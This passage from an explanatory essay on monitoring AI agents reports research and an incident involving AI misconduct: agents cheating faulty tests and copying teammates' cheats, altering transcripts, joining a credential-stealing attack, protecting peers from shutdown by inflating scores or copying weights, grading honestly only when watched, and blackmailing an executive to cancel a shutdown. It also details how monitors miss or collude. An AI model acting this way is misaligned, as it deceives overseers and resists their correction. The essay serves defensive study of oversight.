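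Sun and colleagues also tried organizing the evidence. Their software groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported, and arranges these groups by task. It also links each item to its place in the original record. On the third part of the benchmark, this helped the monitor find correct evidence in a larger share of records with all eight models. The gains ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points. Among the longest records, the average across three models rose from 42% to 53%.

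To find out whether the arrangement itself helped, the researchers gave three of the models the same evidence without the grouping by task or the links between tasks:

| Monitor | Original record | Organized by task | Same evidence, not organized by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 54% |

Without the grouping, two of the models did slightly worse than with the original record, and the third lost half of its gain. With only 100 records, any of these differences could be due to chance, but all three models moved in the same direction.

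The benchmark also provides actual false alarm rates, from a separate test in which half of the examples contained a decision worth reporting. The monitors wrongly flagged between 12% and 88% of the harmless examples, depending on the model, the task and how the evidence was arranged. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the original records in the third part, flagged 90% of the records that it should have flagged and 88% of those that it should not have, so its high catch rate came from flagging nearly everything. Organizing the evidence raised GLM-5.3's catch rate from 46% to 54% and cut its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%.

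Even a rate of 12% would produce about 120,000 false alarms in a million sessions. This is only loosely comparable to the earlier illustration. These monitors were meant to detect decisions that a user might want to check, which are much more common than attacks or thefts, and an unnecessary question to a user is less of a burden than a security investigation.

### What an agent's reasoning adds

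The kind of text that a monitor reads may matter more than the amount. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI) compared monitors that could read only an agent's written reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or everything. In one evaluation, agents attempted a programming task that was impossible to do honestly, so any agent whose code passed the tests must have cheated, and the monitor had to detect the cheating. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they could try to trick the tests, while others cheated without mentioning it.

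Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only the actions, and those that read everything generally did best. Agents that reasoned longer were also usually easier to monitor. This complicates the idea that monitors do worse simply because they have too much to read, since the longer text often explained what the agent was doing. It also helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and let the monitor read the agent's reasoning about them.

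A 2026 paper, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that current monitors often did better with less information. The two results are compatible if some additional text explains an agent's behavior and some distracts from it.

Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the share of problems they catch by the share of harmless cases they leave alone. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. GPT-5.6 Luna, which caught 90% of problems but left only 12% of harmless cases alone, would score 0.11, so a monitor can't score well by flagging nearly everything. The score also allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. But the monitor in the illustration of a million sessions would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90, even though 99% of its alarms are false. To decide how many reviewers to hire,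 a company would also need to know how rare real problems are.

### AI analysts after the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had plenty of access but very little time. Two worked at METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Even if each had been only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all.

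The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example from 1 to 5. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as innocuous. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

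The agents' transcripts contained evidence that the agents had altered them, but a general search for deception missed it. The investigators found the alterations only during follow-up work. They then searched specifically for alterations and found 96 cases, but this search missed others they already knew about.

The investigators also had to read what the analysts wrote, which ran to well over a thousand pages. These pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. One of the three concerned agents that evaded security checks.

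METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI.

Access mattered here too. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't learn that agents had successfully altered transcripts until their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set. They also used the larger set for a random check of their coverage, which can reveal gaps that nobody thought to look for. They picked 100 messages at random and had an analyst look for the agents that wrote them. It found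 the exact action behind 93 of the messages, and probably the right agent for six more.

### Selecting evidence and withholding it

A monitor that reads only selected passages misses the rest, as it would if it were confined to a compartment, but it can correct a bad selection if the passages come with references to the full transcript. The FBI agents who read the CIA's edited reports had no hint that Khallad's name was missing. The officials who read Magic were less able to correct an omission than such a monitor but more able than the FBI agents, because they had seen the earlier messages but could not keep them.

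Changing only the order of the evidence withholds nothing, and the experiment with ungrouped evidence suggests that order can affect what a monitor finds. Selecting passages is riskier, because a monitor that can open the full transcript but never does won't see what was omitted. A company can test for this by having the monitor read a random sample of sessions in full and counting the problems it missed in the selected versions.

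Selection also depends on what the person selecting expects to find. Someone selecting messages in 1941 for evidence of a Japanese advance southward would probably have left out the request about Pearl Harbor. Sun and colleagues' software partly avoids this problem when sorting records of agents' work, because it groups evidence by task rather than by how suspicious it looks. But, like Clio, it would still separate the parts of a plot spread across three unrelated tasks.

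Something still has to read everything before it can select or arrange it, so the secrets remain exposed at that point. This step doesn't require an AI model. Sun and colleagues' software uses fixed rules to group material, so it can't follow instructions an attacker has planted in a transcript, although an attacker who knew the rules might be able to arrange text to mislead it. The monitor that judges the evidence could then start with the organized version and request originals as needed, with a record of each request. It would have wide access but read only a small part of what it could open.

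## Whether agents with a wide view report problems or join in

An agent that has all the evidence of a problem and understands it may still tell nobody, or may join in. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel says he used to doubt that many AI agents could sustain a conspiracy, because it would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. He changed his mind after the July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board. Investigators found no agent that had told a human. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of telling one, the chance that none would do so was about 6 in a million.

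### Agents that considered telling someone

METR used AI analysts to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to what other agents were doing. The search found ten possible cases, and METR judged three to six of them to be real. None of those agents tried to alert anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that about half a dozen agents had thought of alerting humans and all had decided against it.

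One agent reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another thought there was nobody to tell, writing "We can notify? No user." Cotra points out that the agents had full internet access by then and could have sent an email. One agent did consider emailing a stranger, but only to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked for permission on the message board and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

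Some agents asked each other before acting. One that came across a private key used the board to call for urgent containment. If agents like these had an obvious way to reach a person, some might use it. We can't tell from the incident whether they would, because OpenAI's agents apparently had no such channel.

A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads to Hugging Face, and it stayed out of the attack entirely. Another decided it would be unethical to use a key it had to restart or delete Hugging Face's computers, but it kept using other stolen credentials. Most doubts had less effect. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined.

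Six cases are too few to show what agents do once they consider reporting. Even if such agents reported a third of the time, there would be a 9% chance that all six stayed silent. The evidence is stronger that agents rarely considered reporting at all. But METR's analysts missed other things in the same transcripts. The transcripts also came only from agents that had taken part in the board, so they may exclude some that found it and stayed away. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, and the agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions.

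### Reporting a teammate

An experiment can give every agent the same evidence and an easy way to report it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth teammate whose messages the researchers wrote. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail it.

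In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate announced that it had cheated to pass the faulty test and that everyone did the same. In another third, it said it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. The agents then finished their programs and wrote final reports to the user.

When the teammate had admitted cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 90% to 97% of its reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models mentioned it in 0% to 20%. Only 120 of the 420 agents were Claude models, but they wrote about 108 of the 126 reports that mentioned the cheating.

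GPT-5.6 Sol's agents submitted their work as soon as the tests passed and never read the teammate's message, so their silence doesn't show that they were protecting anyone. The other models usually read the message.

The instructions for half of the teams said that a human auditor would review their chat. This made no reliable difference to the reporting rate, which was 31% for these teams and 29% for the others. An agent may have assumed that the auditor would see the confession in the chat anyway, much as readers of the CIA's cables in 2000 had reason to think that the FBI already knew.

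The two models that usually reported the teammate were also the only two that never cheated. An agent that has cheated may be reluctant to report another agent for the same thing, but two models from one company are too little evidence to establish that. Reporting was also unusually easy here, because the teammate had confessed without being asked and every agent had to write to the user anyway.

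Agents rarely challenged the teammate directly. None of the 332 agents that read its confession replied in the chat to agree, and two Claude Opus agents urged the teammate to tell its user. Nearly all the disapproval was in the final reports, so a monitor that read only the agents' messages to each other would have missed it.

### Copying a teammate

The teammate's message also changed how often some agents cheated:

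| Model | Teammate said nothing | Teammate reported the faulty test | Teammate admitted cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |

DeepSeek's agents moved furthest in both directions. Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. Among those that cheated, 14% called cheating normal practice after the teammate confessed, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. They often described it as a rule of their own team, although their only evidence was one message.

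Agents can learn to cheat just from seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with similar faulty tests. Teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

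In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat themselves. A shared record can therefore spread misconduct as well as warning signs, which is a reason to remove rejected cheats from view or keep workers' records separate.

Starting a new session reduced cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a different problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had begun with an empty record.

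But wider access can also spread honesty. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 teammates cheated too. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. So honest agents may need official support before others heed them.

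Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude models aren't always more resistant. Both experiments used small programming tasks, and a model may treat a forbidden shortcut in such a task quite differently from a theft.

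### Protecting another model

A monitor's report may lead someone to shut an agent down, and models sometimes try to prevent that. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a model had a routine job, such as grading another model's work or clearing files from a server. While doing the job, it learned that it had worked with the other model before, and that grading honestly or clearing the server thoroughly would get the other model shut down or deleted.

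All eight models tested, from six companies, sometimes protected the other model. They raised its scores, disabled the shutdown, or copied the files that make up the model to another server. They did so even for a model that had been uncooperative, but more often for a cooperative one. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical. Fortune (2026) reports that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told the magazine that the instructions had not mentioned protecting anyone.

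The researchers, quoted in Fortune, suggested that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity." When other researchers repeated part of the work with four models and replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who might be fired, the models protected the human about as often. This result is evidence for reluctance to harm over solidarity. Either would be a problem in a monitor, since reporting a person may get them fired.

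A company could keep a monitor from learning what will happen to the agents it reports and from building up a history with them. But a cross-session monitor needs some history, because it has to remember one odd session to connect it with the next.

### Reporting the people they work for

In May 2025, Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 discovered serious wrongdoing by its users, such as faking data from a drug trial. When the model could use a command line and had been instructed to take initiative, it frequently locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic didn't report an exact rate. It warned that the behavior could misfire when an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

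A true accusation can also do harm if it goes to the wrong people. Apollo Research counts whistleblowing among the ways an AI model could become an insider threat, because a model could secretly leak classified evidence of a crime to a newspaper.

Agents with narrow access are at particular risk of making false accusations, because they may see enough to suspect someone but not enough to clear them. Suppose the invoice agent sees a manager approve three payments of $4,900 to one supplier, and the company audits any payment of $5,000 or more. This looks like fraud, but the contract, which the agent can't open, may call for three deliveries at $4,900 each. An innocent manager may lose their job if the agent writes to the police, whereas a reviewer who can open the contract can clear up the mistake in a few minutes.

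An agent that suspects a manager of stealing should be able to ask someone outside the manager's department to investigate, but should not be able to punish anyone itself. This outside review is needed even if the agent rarely suspects honest managers, because when very few managers steal, most of those it accuses may still be innocent.

Wider access would let the agent check the contract, but would also give it more to misuse. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email. Claude learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. To make the threat, Claude combined facts from separate messages, which a company would also want a monitor to do. The researchers had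 built the scenario to tempt the model, and Anthropic has since reported that a later model's blackmail rate was near zero.

### The monitor as an insider

A monitor that can read everything is a more valuable target for a spy or thief than any worker. Robert Hanssen read the FBI's files on its hunt for a Russian spy, and Edward Snowden's job as an administrator gave him access to files unrelated to his work, so neither had to recruit the people who used those files. An attacker who took control of a monitor would gain the same kind of access and also learn what the company had noticed. Attackers may also target the monitoring software itself. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security tool.

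A monitor can also do harm without leaking anything. Graves compares AI models that help intelligence analysts to Kim Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet section of Britain's foreign intelligence service while spying for the Soviet Union. Philby stole secrets, but he later became the service's liaison with American intelligence in Washington, so he also knew whom both services suspected and could influence what they believed. A monitor chooses which sessions people will look at and describes those sessions to them. Restricting it to a fixed list of alerts would limit the secrets it could send out, but it could still withhold an alert about an important session.

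This can happen even when the monitor isn't hostile. When METR asked a second AI analyst to check a misleadingly mild account of an attack on Hugging Face, the analyst suggested that the account might be too harsh, because the attacking agent had the message board's approval. The extra context had made the analyst more lenient. Cotra says she would be very concerned about future monitors colluding with the agents they watch.

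### When copies fail together

People who become spies usually have their own reasons and choose their own moment. Even in 1985, when Aldrich Ames, Edward Lee Howard and Hanssen were all giving secrets to Moscow, each had made the decision separately. Compartments rely on this independence, because it means that if one officer turns, the colleague with access to the next compartment is probably still loyal.

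Copies of one AI model share the same training and tend to respond to a situation in the same way. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, neither of the two Claude models cheated in any of its 180 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all 180 of its runs. If a company had used one of these models for ten separate jobs, either all ten agents would have cheated or none would have. Ten copies clearly provide much less protection than ten people. Patel compares a group of such agents to one person, which slightly overstates their similarity, since one of OpenAI's agents declined to join an attack that hundreds of others joined.

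In the earlier example, ten workers in separate compartments each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the company loses a tenth of its secrets about once a decade. If they always fail together, failures happen only about once a century, but the company loses all its secrets instead of keeping most of them.

Shared weaknesses reduce detection more. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the workers' failures when its weaknesses are unrelated to theirs. If 30% of the failures come from a weakness the monitor shares, and it misses all of those, it catches only 63% overall. A perfect copy that failed whenever the workers did would catch none.

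One advantage of similarity is that test results for a model should apply to all its copies. If a company finds that a model almost always reports misconduct, every copy should do the same, whereas interviewing one honest employee reveals little about the next. But the test conditions have to match those the copies will work in. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 4% or 94% of the time depending on what was in its team's record, so a test of one agent working alone would have been badly misleading.

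### Checking the monitor

The most obvious remedy is to use a different model as the monitor. The models in the cheating experiment differed so much that a company could have paired one that always cheated with one that never did. But models from different companies can share a weakness, as the eight models that protected others from shutdown did. Using a different model from the same company may help even less. According to Patel's reading of OpenAI's report, the agents that took over its research cluster ran on a newer model than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet they found the older agents' messages and continued their work. A monitor from another company also gives a second supplier access to the secrets, unless the customer can run the model on its own computers.

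Several monitors with different views are harder to fool than a single monitor. One might read the agents' reasoning, another only their actions, and a third only the records of what left the network. An agent's persuasive excuse could sway the first monitor, but the third would never see it. If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, only 1% of problems get past both. If the second monitor also misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both, which is still better than the 10% that get past one.

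The company then has to decide whether to act on one monitor's alarm or only when the monitors agree. Ozer and colleagues used two AI judges from different companies to decide whether agents had called cheating normal. The judges agreed 93% of the time, but two judges labeling agents at random with the same overall rates would have agreed about 85% of the time, because most agents made no such claim. After a person settled the disagreements, 38 agents in the teams with a cheating teammate counted as having made the claim. Requiring both judges to agree would have reduced that count to 22. Acting on either judge's alarm would have caught more but given a person more false alarms to check.

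**Human review of random samples** can reveal mistakes that all the models share. In the same study, a person who couldn't see the judges' answers coded a random fifth of the material. This kind of review catches common errors well but is likely to miss a rare betrayal. If a monitor conceals one session in 10,000, someone who reads 1,000 sessions at random has only about a 10% chance of finding a concealed one.

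Planting sessions with known problems and checking whether the monitor reports them is more efficient. A monitor that hides a tenth of problems has a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 such tests. But the monitor has to treat the tests like real work, and some of the models that protected others behaved better when they thought someone was watching. According to Graves, an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into text suggested that two Claude models recognized tests more often than they said in their answers. Graves recommends rechecking AI models throughout their use, as agencies do with people who hold security clearances, and working out which past judgments to reopen if a model proves unreliable. For a monitor, that would mean reviewing the sessions it had cleared.

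All these checks depend on **logs that neither the workers nor the monitor can alter**. A separate system can record each action and prevent anyone from editing old entries. It can also attach to each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone has to keep a copy of the latest code where the monitor can't reach it, or an intruder could recalculate all the codes.

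Such a log proves only that nobody changed an entry afterwards, not that the entry was true. METR found altered transcripts with misleading new entries, but none in which OpenAI's agents had succeeded in changing old ones. The recorder should therefore run outside any machine the agents control. It should also log what the monitor reads and which sessions the monitor dismisses, so that someone can later ask why.

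### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that reads every session also reads much that is unrelated to wrongdoing. Employees may ask an agent about a medical appointment, a divorce, or how to word a complaint about their manager. The company might collect this material to catch thieves and later use it to find out who is looking for another job. The stored sessions would also be valuable to anyone who broke in.

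Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each starts 50 sessions a day for 250 working days a year. The monitor reads 12.5 million sessions a year. If it wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, human reviewers will open about 12,500 harmless sessions, or about 12 per employee. Most people would probably mind a person reading these sessions more than software reading the rest, although some would mind both.

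Privacy can affect security too. Employees who know that the company reads everything may take sensitive questions, and company documents, to an agent on their own phone, which the company doesn't monitor. Trying to monitor everything in the same way could therefore make a company's monitoring less complete.

The company might do better to read all the sessions in which agents can move money, change permissions or send data outside, and only a sample of those in which they draft text. But a plot can begin in a drafting session, so sampling would miss some plots. The company could also delete harmless sessions after a few months. That limits what a thief can steal from the archive, but investigators may later need a deleted session that had seemed harmless.

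Another option is to replace each employee's name with a code before the monitor reads anything. If the code stays the same across sessions, the monitor can still connect three odd requests from one person. Two people from different departments would have to agree before anyone could look up the name. But the content of a request can still reveal who sent it. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about the head of the Denver office, for example, has often said enough to identify themselves.
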